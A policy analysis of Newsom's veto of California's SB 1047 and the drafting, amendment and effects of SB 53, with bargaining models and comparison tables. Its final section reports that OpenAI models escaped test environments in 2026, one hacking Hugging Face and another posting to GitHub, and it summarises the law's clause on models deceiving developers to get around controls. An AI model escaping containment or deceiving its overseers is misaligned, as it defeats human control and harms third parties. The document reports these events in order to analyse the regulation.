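Newsom also said that any framework had to keep pace with the technology. The bill partly met this concern by requiring the Government Operations Agency to update the computing threshold every year, taking into account models identified as likely to cause critical harm. But the agency could not change the $100 million minimum, which would rise only with inflation. As computing became cheaper, the minimum would exclude increasingly capable models. If a training run of 10^26 operations cost $120 million and the price of computing then halved, a second run of the same size would cost $60 million, and the model would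 not be covered, however dangerous it was.

Wiener could have addressed this objection by removing the minimum cost, or by letting the agency cover a cheaper model after tests showed that it was dangerous. Regulating models by their actual risk from the start would be harder, because the duties that applied before training would need some other trigger.

### The smaller models

Newsom warned that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as large ones or more so, and that the bill could therefore give the public a "false sense of security." The bill did not cover those models, except in its whistleblower protections. The exclusion was deliberate, because a lower threshold would have imposed costs on small companies and academic researchers. Anthropic saw the focus on large developers as a strength of the bill.

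A redraft could have covered more models, but it isn't clear that Newsom wanted one. In the same passage, he worried about curtailing innovation, and he later complained that the bill applied strict standards even to basic functions. Senator Scott Wiener, in his office's press release *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, summed up the criticisms as being that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far." Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, did not believe for a moment that Newsom thought the bill wasn't comprehensive enough.

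The two complaints are compatible, since a governor might want light duties on many models instead of heavy duties on a few. But a legislator trying to place Newsom on a scale from no regulation to very strict regulation would have learned little from this part of the message, because one complaint implied a broader bill and the other a lighter one. If Wiener had taken the complaint about small models literally and extended all of SB 1047's duties to them, the industry would have liked the bill even less.

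### Where a model is used

Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments," made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and instead applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This description is largely correct, because the bill did not contain those categories. Its duties applied to a model as a whole, so a developer could not avoid them by showing that most customers used the model to write emails.

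But where a company deploys a model has little bearing on the risk of the catastrophes the bill covered. Someone who wanted help making a biological weapon could ask a general-purpose chatbot that other people were using for homework. Deployment in a hospital or a bank matters much more for mistaken or biased decisions, which the bill did not address. Rules based on where a model is used would also take effect too late to protect it from theft during training.

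This was an objection of principle, closely related to NetChoice's complaint about regulating development instead of misuse. Wiener could have added an exemption for low-risk uses, but it would have done little for developers of general-purpose models, because the same model has both risky and harmless uses. A bill that fully met the objection would regulate particular uses of AI and leave the training of frontier models largely alone. Fortune (2024) reported that Newsom had called for a future bill limited to high-risk uses. The veto message contains no such request, and his promise to work on legislation was broad enough to include other approaches.

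### The demand for evidence

Newsom refused to settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities." In other words, he wanted evidence about how quickly AI systems were improving and what they would soon be able to do. Such evidence can exist before a catastrophe, so the demand was consistent with his statement that California should not wait for one.

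Lofgren had made a similar argument in an August letter, writing that researchers had not yet developed the standards and evaluations needed to apply the bill, and that it was based on hypothetical dangers when AI was already causing discrimination and spreading misinformation. The veto message shares some of her wording, including the need to "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety" and the description of the field as "still in its infancy." This overlap suggests that whoever drafted the message had read her letter, but does not prove it, since the remark about infancy was common at the time. CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, also used it when welcoming the veto.

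The bill's timetable gave the argument some support. Developers could face penalties for violations from 1 January 2026, but the Government Operations Agency had until 1 January 2027 to issue its first guidance on preventing unreasonable risks. The yearly audits also began in 2026, up to a year before the agency's rules for auditors were due. But the final text only required companies to consider applicable guidance, which does not match Lofgren's claim that they would have to adhere to guidance that did not exist. Developers would also write their own protocols and could revise them as the science improved.

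Wiener called the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd," because leading AI experts had helped to write it. Their support is evidence that the concern was serious, but Newsom had asked for an analysis of trends. Anthropic came closer to providing one in its letter, which cited its work with specialists in biological and cyber threats and predicted that AI could allow serious misuse within one to three years. Anthropic also accepted that methods for reducing these risks were changing too quickly for detailed rules. It therefore favored a law that required companies to have a safety process without dictating what was in it, and thought the amended SB 1047 came reasonably close to that.

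Newsom's objection was procedural, since no change to a clause could supply the missing evidence. It may also have been sincere. Thad Kousser, a political scientist, suggested to KQED that many people in Sacramento could not judge the competing technical claims, and that a veto may have seemed the safer choice. A veto can be a reasonable response to a proposal that the responder cannot evaluate, as the earlier model showed. But Newsom did not say in his veto message how much evidence would be enough, or set a date for producing it. He did announce the same day that he would work with experts including Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher who had publicly opposed the bill.

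### What Newsom left out and what he endorsed

Newsom does not mention the duty of reasonable care, the penalties, the audits, the shutdown requirement, the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, the checks on computing customers or the whistleblower protections in his veto message. He names the Board of Frontier Models in his summary of the bill but does not criticise the board. He also does not mention open-source models, which the members of Congress had made central to their case.

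Newsom's silence about a provision in his veto message is only weak evidence that he accepted it. He had rejected the way the bill chose which models to regulate, so he had no need to discuss what it required of them. His complaint about "stringent standards" could refer to any of the bill's duties. His remark in September about a chilling effect also suggests that he was more concerned about the burden on companies than the message indicates.

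Newsom was more definite about the opponents' argument for leaving regulation to the federal government. OpenAI (2024) had argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security, and Lofgren and Eshoo had also wanted California to defer to Washington. Newsom thought California had a role, and wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted," especially if Congress did not act. Wiener could reasonably conclude that Newsom would not veto a second bill merely because it was a state bill.

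Wiener could also take some encouragement from Newsom's statement that "safety protocols must be adopted," since such protocols were central to SB 1047. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports Wiener's observation that even OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill. Newsom's statement left open whether the law should set a standard for these protocols or only require companies to publish them.

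Newsom also wanted "severe consequences for bad actors" that were clear and enforceable. Those consequences could include penalties for a developer that ignored its own safety protocol. But "bad actors" could also mean only criminals who misuse a model, in which case Newsom had not endorsed any of the liability that SB 1047 would have placed on developers.

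## How did the veto turn into a new draft?

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for the evidence he thought SB 1047 lacked. Wiener used their report to turn SB 53, which began as a statement of intent, into a transparency bill. In September 2025, after talks with the governor's office and industry, he made the bill milder and dropped its requirement for independent audits.

### The experts and their assignment

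Newsom gave the task to Fei-Fei Li, who co-directs Stanford's institute for human-centred AI; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, the dean of computing at UC Berkeley. They led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener quotes their assignment as including "an empirical, science-based trajectory analysis of frontier models," which is close to the wording of Newsom's veto message.

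Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, but the outside reviewers of the group's draft included Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had both signed a letter supporting it. The group published the draft on 18 March 2025 and received more than 60 comments. Academia, industry and civil society each contributed at least a quarter of them. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues published the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), on 17 June and took no position on any bill.

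The group relied on the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts, for its account of how quickly AI might improve. Those experts disagreed about whether progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. The group did not produce its own forecast, but reviewed recent test results and considered what kind of evidence a legislature needs before it acts.

On that question, Bommasani and colleagues gave Wiener useful support. They argued that policymakers can rely on simulations, theory and historical comparison as well as harm that has already happened. They wrote that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. They also found that evidence of two dangers, AI help with weapons and loss of human control over AI, had grown since the veto and even since their March draft. For example, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert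 virologists on a test, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

### What the working group recommended

The group summed up its approach as "trust but verify." It reasoned that developers know the most about their own models, so the state should make them publish what they know and let outsiders check it. Bommasani and colleagues wanted developers to disclose more about their training data, safety and security practices, testing before release, and effects after release. They cited a 2024 index that gave major developers average transparency scores of 31 percent on how they reduce risks and 15 percent on the effects of their models in use.

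They considered third-party assessment essential because outsiders are more numerous and varied than a company's own testers and have no commercial stake in the result. Companies' terms of service often forbid independent researchers to test models for safety, so their main proposal on this subject was a "safe harbor" that would legally protect those researchers. They did not propose compulsory yearly audits in that discussion. Some commenters on the draft had warned that the field lacked agreed standards and experienced evaluators.

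The group suggested that lawmakers consider whistleblower protections for employees who report dangerous conduct even when it breaks no law, such as releasing a model in violation of the company's own safety policy. It did not decide whether the law should also protect contractors, which would improve accountability but cost companies more, and it deliberately did not address enforcement.

It recommended requiring developers to report incidents and allowing users to report them too. It also advised the state to start with a short, tightly defined list of harms and add to it with experience, because a broad definition could bury important reports among trivial ones.

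The group's advice on thresholds partly matched Newsom's objection to SB 1047. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that computing power is a poor predictor of risk and that a law should not rely on it alone. But it could work as a first filter to find models that need closer attention. The group also warned against general measures of company size, since a small firm such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek can build an influential model. It wanted officials to be able to replace whatever measure a law uses, as well as adjust the threshold.

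The group's eight main principles do not include a duty of care, a ban on releasing dangerous models or a shutdown requirement. The group did not reject these measures, but it gave Wiener no help in reviving them. Its text offered much more support for a transparency bill.

### SB 53 before the final report

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, more than two months before the working group published its draft. The first text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) only declared an intent to pass safeguards for frontier models, which might include the working group's findings. This placeholder reserved a bill number and a place in the Legislature's schedule for whatever the group recommended. In the bargaining models, this corresponds to a lower probability of breakdown.

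MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes the February version of SB 53 as largely a whistleblower bill. The bill also included CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster. Both ideas came from SB 1047, and Newsom had criticised neither in his veto message. The Senate passed this limited version 37 to 0 on 28 May, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53 Unfinished Business* (2025).

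### The summer amendments

Wiener expanded the bill on 8 July, three weeks after the final report. The new text applied to any developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. It required these developers to publish a safety protocol, a report on each new model, and their assessments of risks from models they used internally. They would have to report serious safety incidents to the Attorney General within 15 days. From 2027 the Attorney General would update the definition of a covered developer by regulation.

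Bennett (2025), a consultant to the Assembly's privacy committee, wrote in *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)* that the bill was meant to implement the working group's recommendations. Bennett connected each of the bill's main duties to a passage in the group's report. The bill's sponsors, three advocacy groups, did the same in their letter of support.

On 16 July the committee amended the bill again, mostly to make it stricter. Developers would have to say at what point they considered a model's capabilities dangerous, and whether they could shut down a model under their control. Unlike SB 1047, the bill did not require them to have that ability. If an incident posed an imminent threat, they would have 24 hours to tell law enforcement. The committee also limited the bill to companies with annual revenue above $100 million, to spare start-ups.

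The most important addition was a yearly third-party audit of whether each developer was following its own safety protocol. According to Bennett, this implemented the working group's advice on outside assessment, and the committee delayed it until 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The group had emphasised independent checks, but the committee itself decided to require a yearly audit. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reports that the committee added the audits and other requirements despite renewed objections from the technology industry.

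### The final changes

In early September Wiener amended the bill on the Assembly floor. The table compares the main provisions at each stage.

| Provision | Text of 8 July | Committee amendments, 16 July | Text of 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits | None | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Revenue needed for the full duties to apply | None | Above $100 million | Above $500 million |
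| Updates to the definition of covered developers | Attorney General, by regulation | No change | Legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Public | No change | Confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Theft of a model's weights | Always reportable | No change | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No change | No |
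| Maximum penalty | Unspecified | $10 million | $1 million |

Wiener may have cut the audits a few days before the final text. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an Assembly staff analysis of the 2 September text, already gives the $500 million threshold and does not mention audits. The analysis is not fully reliable, because its summary also includes a rule for computing clusters that matches none of the provisions it lists. The 2 September text still let the Attorney General change the definition of a covered developer and still protected contractors. Both provisions were gone by 5 September.

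A few changes made the bill broader or stricter. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold now had to publish basic information about their models, and the definition of a catastrophe changed from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. But most of the changes favoured developers. The final text also stopped cities and counties from regulating frontier models, and excused false statements about risk that developers made reasonably and in good faith.

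The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote that the bill had become narrower "to address opposition concerns," but did not name the opponents behind each change. In the hearing transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener said he had worked intensively with stakeholders "including the administration." Adam Billen of Encode, one of the sponsors, attributed the last amendments to negotiations with both the governor's administration and stakeholders. Neither Wiener nor Billen mentioned the audits at that hearing.

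Newsom's office may therefore have asked Wiener to drop the audits, but the evidence does not establish that. Industry groups could have asked him to, or Wiener could have offered to do so in exchange for something else. Dropping the audits went against the experts' advice. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the audits had been in line with the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation.

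Billen said the amendments brought the bill closer to the group's recommendations, and some of them did. The group had wanted a narrow definition of reportable incidents, and it thought companies could give sensitive information to the government at little risk if officials kept it secure. It had taken no position on contractors. But it had warned against thresholds based on company size, and the final bill raised the revenue threshold fivefold. The final bill also made the definitions harder to update by giving the Department of Technology only an advisory role.

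### Supporters and opponents

Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only cautious support, endorsed SB 53. In a letter reproduced by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, Anthropic said it preferred the bill's disclosure rules to the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates". It said that it and several competitors already followed most of these practices, but argued that a law would still help because companies might otherwise cut back on safety and disclosure to compete.

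OpenAI and Meta had opposed SB 1047, but on 9 September the Office of Senate Floor Analyses listed neither company as a supporter or opponent of the new bill. At the hearing two days later, Assemblymember Diane Dixon asked Wiener why the large platforms had taken no position. Wiener replied that he could not speak for them. They may have found the bill acceptable, or preferred to leave the argument to their trade associations.

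Those associations were less hostile than they had been to SB 1047. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless Wiener amended it further, though they thanked him for the changes so far. They wanted lower penalties, 60 days to correct violations, more protection for trade secrets, and no special whistleblower rules for AI companies.

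In their joint letter, the three associations also cited the working group in arguing against the bill. They were right that the group had warned against thresholds based on company size. They had weaker support for their objection to sending the state regular summaries of internal risks. They quoted the group's advice to be careful about disclosing specific vulnerabilities, but that advice concerned public disclosure, and the summaries would be confidential.

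### The votes and the signature

Because Wiener had changed the bill so much on the floor, it went back to the privacy committee, which approved it by 12 votes to 1 on 11 September. The Assembly passed it the next day by a provisional count of 45 to 7, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

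The Senate had passed SB 1047 by almost the same margin, 30 to 9. Both houses' memberships had changed since then, but a much milder bill had attracted no more support in the Senate. Wiener probably did not need the September concessions to win a majority. They make more sense as a way to win Newsom's signature, or to reduce the industry pressure on him to issue another veto.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. He called it "responsive to the recommendations" of the expert report. Li, Cuéllar and Chayes were a little more reserved, saying the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report. Wiener thanked Newsom for convening their group and for "working with us to refine the legislation."

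Newsom also issued a signing message. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes his hope that California would shape "well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders," especially without a comprehensive federal framework. Bommasani and colleagues had written that the state could provide a blueprint for "well-balanced policies beyond its borders." Newsom or his staff evidently borrowed from their report to explain his decision.

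### What the experts did for the bargaining

The working group may have helped SB 53 by showing the Legislature what Newsom would accept, or by making a second veto harder for him to justify. These explanations imply different limits on how strict the new bill could be.

Suppose the status quo is at 0 and Newsom's ideal point is at 0.4, so he would sign anything up to 0.8. If the report only informed the Legislature, that limit stayed the same, but Wiener had a better idea of where it was and could avoid another veto. Now suppose that vetoing a bill that followed his own experts' advice would have been as bad for Newsom as moving policy another 0.1 from his ideal point. He would then have signed anything up to 0.9, including some bills he would previously have vetoed.

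The timing and content of the July amendments are good evidence that Wiener used the report as a guide to drafting. He had planned to do so since January, and he added the transparency duties soon after the final version appeared. MultiState suggested that the report "perhaps gave the green light" for the expansion. But Wiener could have followed the report without learning Newsom's preferences from it, because the group wrote independently and did not claim to speak for Newsom. Its advice was informative about Newsom's preferences only if he was likely to respect the experts he had chosen.

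The talks with the administration gave Wiener more direct information. Newsom's staff could tell him which clauses were a problem before the Legislature voted, which by Wiener's account they had not done in 2024. The group's report cannot explain why Wiener dropped the audits or raised the revenue threshold, since its advice weighed against both changes. If those changes reflected what Newsom would sign, Wiener learned it from the talks.

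There is also good evidence that supporters tried to make a veto harder to justify. In his statements in the bill analyses, Wiener repeatedly called the experts "Governor Newsom's" working group, and Anthropic told legislators that the bill was in keeping with the governor's direction. The legislative findings in the September text reproduced by AGORA cite the report as evidence that advances in AI could pose catastrophic risks. If Newsom had vetoed SB 53 for lack of evidence, he would have had to explain why the report he had requested was not enough.

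It is much less certain that this pressure affected Newsom. His praise for the report is consistent with his having felt pressure, but he could have said the same about a bill he had liked from the start. The report may also have changed his mind about the risks, as in Kim and colleagues' model of a study that informs both sides. In that case he would have accepted a stricter bill than before even without pressure.

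The final text does not help distinguish these explanations, because it was mild enough that Newsom might have signed it in 2024. The July version, with its audits and larger penalties, would have been a better test, but it never reached him. Any pressure the report put on Newsom was too weak to keep the audits in the bill.

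## Which provisions of SB 1047 survived in SB 53, and did the stated reasons predict which?

SB 53 kept the feature of SB 1047 that Newsom had criticised most directly, a threshold based on computing power. It left out the duty of care, the audits and the shutdown requirement, none of which he had mentioned in his veto message. A bill drafted to follow that message closely would have been very different from the one he signed.

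### The two final texts

The table compares the bill that the California Legislature sent Newsom in 2024 with the law he signed in 2025. The text of the signed law comes from GovBuddy's *SB 53*. "Weakened" means that a rule on the subject survived but requires less of developers or protects fewer people.

| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties only above $500 million of revenue | Computing threshold kept, revenue test new |
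| Safety framework | A protocol that would satisfy the duty of care | A description of the developer's own approach | Weakened |
| Duty of care | "Reasonable care"; no release at "unreasonable risk" | None | Dropped |
| Pre-release testing | Required, with records that let others repeat the tests | Published summaries of assessments under the developer's framework | Weakened |
| Shutdown | Ability to carry out a "full shutdown" | None | Dropped |
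| Audits | Yearly, by an independent auditor | None, but developers disclose any use of outside evaluators | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Weakened |
| Whistleblowers | All employees, plus contractors and advisers working on critical risks | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Weakened |
| Computing buyers | Cloud companies check large customers | None | Dropped |
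| Public computing cluster | A plan for CalCompute, if funded | The same, due a year later | Kept |
| Oversight body | Nine-member Board of Frontier Models | None | Dropped |
| Penalties | Up to 10 percent of the training run's computing cost, then 30 percent, plus damages | Up to $1 million per violation | Weakened |
| Models used inside the company | Same limits as for release | Regular confidential risk summaries to the state | Reports new, limits dropped |

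Removing the cost test made the law slightly broader, because a large training run no longer escapes coverage when computing becomes cheaper. The revenue test narrowed it more. A frontier developer with $400 million of revenue only has to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It does not need a safety framework. SB 53 sets no fine for a smaller developer that ignores these duties, because the section on fines applies only to large frontier developers.

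A large developer's framework must describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity and the use of outside evaluators. A promise to withhold any model that crosses a fixed danger threshold would count as an approach, but so would a promise only to consider extra safeguards. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill "very light-touch."

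SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in that the Attorney General can seek a fine when a large developer breaks its own framework, even if the breach harms nobody. The rule also gives developers a reason to promise little, since a vague commitment is hard to break. A developer can rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 uses the phrase "due care" only in its legislative findings, where it creates no obligation. Developers remain subject to general laws on negligence and deception because SB 53 leaves duties under other laws in place. But SB 53 gives courts no guidance on how careful a frontier developer should be, while SB 1047 listed factors for them to weigh.

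The definition of a reportable incident changed more than the deadline did. Under SB 1047, an incident was reportable if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, short of an actual catastrophe, a theft or loss of control is reportable only if it kills or injures someone. If there is no catastrophe and nobody is hurt, an incident is reportable only if a model deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

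SB 1047 would have protected an engineer outside the safety team who warned about a danger that broke no law. SB 53 does not, though general labour law still covers that engineer when reporting a violation. The final text of SB 53 protects only employees, although the Future of Privacy Forum lists contractors as protected too. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late amendments that narrowed eligibility. If a qualifying employee shows in court that their report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

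SB 53 drops SB 1047's limits on internal use, including the duty to send the Attorney General a statement within 30 days of first using a model for anything beyond training, testing and legal compliance. Large developers must instead send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The state gets more regular information about unreleased models, but SB 53 gives it no power to stop their use.

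For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million threshold.

### Scoring the veto message

The next table sets what Newsom (2024) asked for or objected to against the law he signed a year later.

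| Newsom's message | What SB 53 does | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Consider "actual risks," not just computing power and cost | Keeps the computing threshold and adds a revenue test | No |
| Smaller models may be just as dangerous | Leaves most of them out | No |
| Consider whether a system's use is high-risk | Requires developers to publish intended uses, but sets the same duties for all of them | No |
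| Avoid "stringent standards" for basic functions | Sets few standards of any kind | Yes |
| Keep pace with the technology | Has companies review frameworks yearly, but leaves changes in coverage to the Legislature | Partly |
| "Safety protocols must be adopted" | Requires large developers to publish and follow one | Yes |
| "Severe consequences for bad actors" that are "clear and enforceable" | Allows enforceable fines, capped at $1 million | Partly |
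| Base the law on empirical evidence | Draws on the expert report | Yes |
| California may act without Congress | Regulates at state level | Yes |

SB 53 matches four of the nine statements in Newsom's veto message. A drafter could not have learned what to change from two of these, on safety protocols and state legislation, because SB 1047 also required safety protocols and was also a state law. The useful matches are the demand for evidence and the complaint about stringent standards. SB 53 met none of Newsom's objections to SB 1047's coverage, which were the most specific in the message.

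The Legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller models might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time." In 2024 Newsom had cited the omission of smaller models as a reason to veto SB 1047. *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025) does not mention smaller models, computing thresholds or high-risk uses. It describes the expert report as a roadmap for regulating frontier AI "prudently and proactively," and much of the message is about how the law would fit with future federal standards.

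Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53, so an objection that applies equally to both bills cannot have been enough on its own to cause the veto. His call for severe consequences is also hard to reconcile with the fines he accepted in SB 53. The fines are enforceable, but few people would call $1 million severe for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. If by "bad actors" he meant criminals who misuse models, SB 53 does nothing about them.

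The governor's silence about a provision predicted its fate no better than his stated reasons did. Of the main provisions he did not mention, only CalCompute came through almost unchanged, and SB 53 dropped or weakened the rest. If Wiener had relied on the earlier principle that silence implies consent, he would have been wrong about most of them.

Anthropic's letter of August 2024 predicted the text of SB 53 better than the veto message did. SB 53 addressed all five of the company's remaining reservations. It leaves out the checks on computing customers and the audits, lengthens the reporting deadline, protects fewer whistleblowers, and provides only for fines when a developer breaks its safety duties. This suggests that the burden on developers explains the changes better than the veto message does, though it does not establish that Newsom shared Anthropic's concerns, because Wiener had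 his own reasons to want the company's support. Newsom had also expressed concern about a "chilling effect" at a technology conference.

### Were size and strictness one complaint?

The best defence of the veto message is that Newsom's objection to coverage depended on what the bill required of the models it covered. A crude threshold matters a great deal if crossing it exposes a company to heavy penalties and a ban on release, but much less if the company only has to publish documents and report serious incidents. Newsom himself connected coverage to requirements when he complained that the bill applied strict standards to basic functions "so long as a large system deploys it." Bommasani and colleagues likewise accepted computing power as a first filter.

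On this reading, Newsom signed a bill with the same threshold because it imposed lighter duties on the companies above it, as his message had correctly indicated. This defence is plausible, and it also fits the demand for evidence. A governor unsure how dangerous frontier models are could reasonably accept a law that gathers information before one that restricts releases.

This supports the view that the veto message was sincere more than the view that it was useful to a drafter. Wiener could have answered the complaint by covering fewer models, exempting low-risk uses or reducing the duties, and Newsom did not indicate which he preferred. Even a drafter who guessed correctly that the duties had to shrink would not have known whether to drop the audits or the shutdown requirement.

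Newsom kept his promise to work with experts, and he signed a bill that drew on their report. The veto message's request for a study was a more reliable guide for legislators than its technical objections, partly because anyone could see whether the governor followed through.

### Why liability fell and transparency survived

A bill's author and a governor may disagree about some clauses much more than others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the author values a liability clause at 5, a transparency clause at 3 and a whistleblower clause at 2, while the governor values them at -6, -1 and -1. The governor also gains 3 from having any law on the subject, perhaps because voters want one. With no law, both get 0, and the governor signs any bill that gives him at least 0.

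| Clauses in the bill | Value to the author | Net value to the governor | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 10 | 3 − 8 = −5 | Veto |
| Liability and transparency | 8 | 3 − 7 = −4 | Veto |
| Liability and whistleblower | 7 | 3 − 7 = −4 | Veto |
| Liability only | 5 | 3 − 6 = −3 | Veto |
| Transparency and whistleblower | 5 | 3 − 2 = 1 | Sign |
| Transparency only | 3 | 3 − 1 = 2 | Sign |
| Whistleblower only | 2 | 3 − 1 = 2 | Sign |

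The best bill available to the author contains the transparency and whistleblower clauses. It leaves out liability, the clause the author values most, because that clause would hurt the governor more than the whole law would benefit him.

A model that places bills on a single line cannot produce this result. Suppose the line measures how much each bill is worth to the author. A bill with only liability is at 5, and so is a bill that combines the transparency and whistleblower clauses. The governor vetoes one and signs the other, although they are at the same point. Measuring bills by how much the governor dislikes them would not help, because the transparency clause and the whistleblower clause would be at the same point even though the author prefers transparency.

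The author would get 5 by dropping liability and keeping the other clauses whole. A one-line model might also suggest softening the whole bill evenly, but the author would get less that way. If the author could reduce every clause to three-eighths of its strength, the governor's loss would fall from 8 to 3 and he would sign, but the author would get 3.75.

The author can do slightly better still. The two-clause bill leaves the governor with a net gain of 1, so the author can add a liability clause at one-sixth strength, which reduces that gain to zero and raises the author's total to about 5.8. SB 53's fines for breaking a published framework resemble a weakened clause of this kind. In this illustration, liability could also return even if the governor disliked it as much as before. If his gain from having a law rose from 3 to 8, he would sign the original bill.

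These numbers were chosen to fit the outcome, so they are not evidence of what Newsom thought about liability. They also value each clause independently, although a whistleblower protection is worth more if the company has a published framework that an employee can accuse it of breaking. Nor do they explain why the veto message didn't name liability. If that was the clause Newsom objected to most, he had good reason to name it while bargaining over the text. He may have left it out because opposing liability for catastrophes would look worse to voters than questioning a technical threshold, but that is a guess.

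### Has SB 53 changed what developers do?

Critics compare SB 53 with the bill it replaced. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, says the law traded away safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) objects that the law requires companies to disclose what they intend to do, but not to show that they can do it or let anyone verify it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

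Supporters think a modest law can still be useful. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), whose co-authors include Cuéllar, one of the leaders of Newsom's expert group, defends SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, but concedes that California needs stronger outside assessment and fuller incident reports. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* approves of the limited scope but warns that quarterly risk summaries could become a formality that companies file even when nothing has changed. The final text reduces that problem a little by letting companies propose a different schedule.

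Much of what SB 53 requires was already common practice. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had voluntarily published frontier AI safety policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills through June 2026, finds that modest measures that matched industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones failed.

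But a company could ignore its own voluntary policy. Drew says in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that xAI published a policy in August 2025 and soon violated it by releasing Grok Code Fast 1. A large developer that did the same after SB 53 took effect in January 2026 would risk a fine.

Companies responded to the new rules. The website TensorFeed reports that Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025 and OpenAI did so in May 2026, each alongside a voluntary policy that the company can revise more freely. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It also found that these frameworks had "weak teeth" and that some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to make decisions. One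 would expect such gaps under a law that lets companies choose their own commitments. The fuller documents cannot be credited to SB 53 alone, because European rules were arriving at about the same time.

Outside groups have used the published commitments to accuse OpenAI of breaking the law. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog's claim that OpenAI broke it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. In September, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported a further allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had not published the risk assessments it had promised, including for the danger of losing control of a model. Both are allegations, but they are now claims that a company broke the law, when before 2026 they would have been complaints about a broken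 promise. That is a real gain over voluntary policies. The two cases also support the prediction that enforcement would rely on outsiders, who can check only what a company has published.

SB 53's incident rules did worse in their first serious test. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the hack triggered no duty to disclose it. KQED reported that OpenAI had disclosed a separate escape the day before, in which an unreleased model got out of an isolated environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. The state concluded that the Hugging Face hack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho 2026) reported that Wiener considered the gap a mistake.

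Under SB 1047, OpenAI would probably have had to report the hack within 72 hours, though it could have disputed that the hack demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. SB 53's narrower definition matched the expert group's advice to start with a short list of harms, but here the list left out the kind of near miss from which a state might learn most. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, noted how far this departed from the usual assumption that companies want fewer rules.

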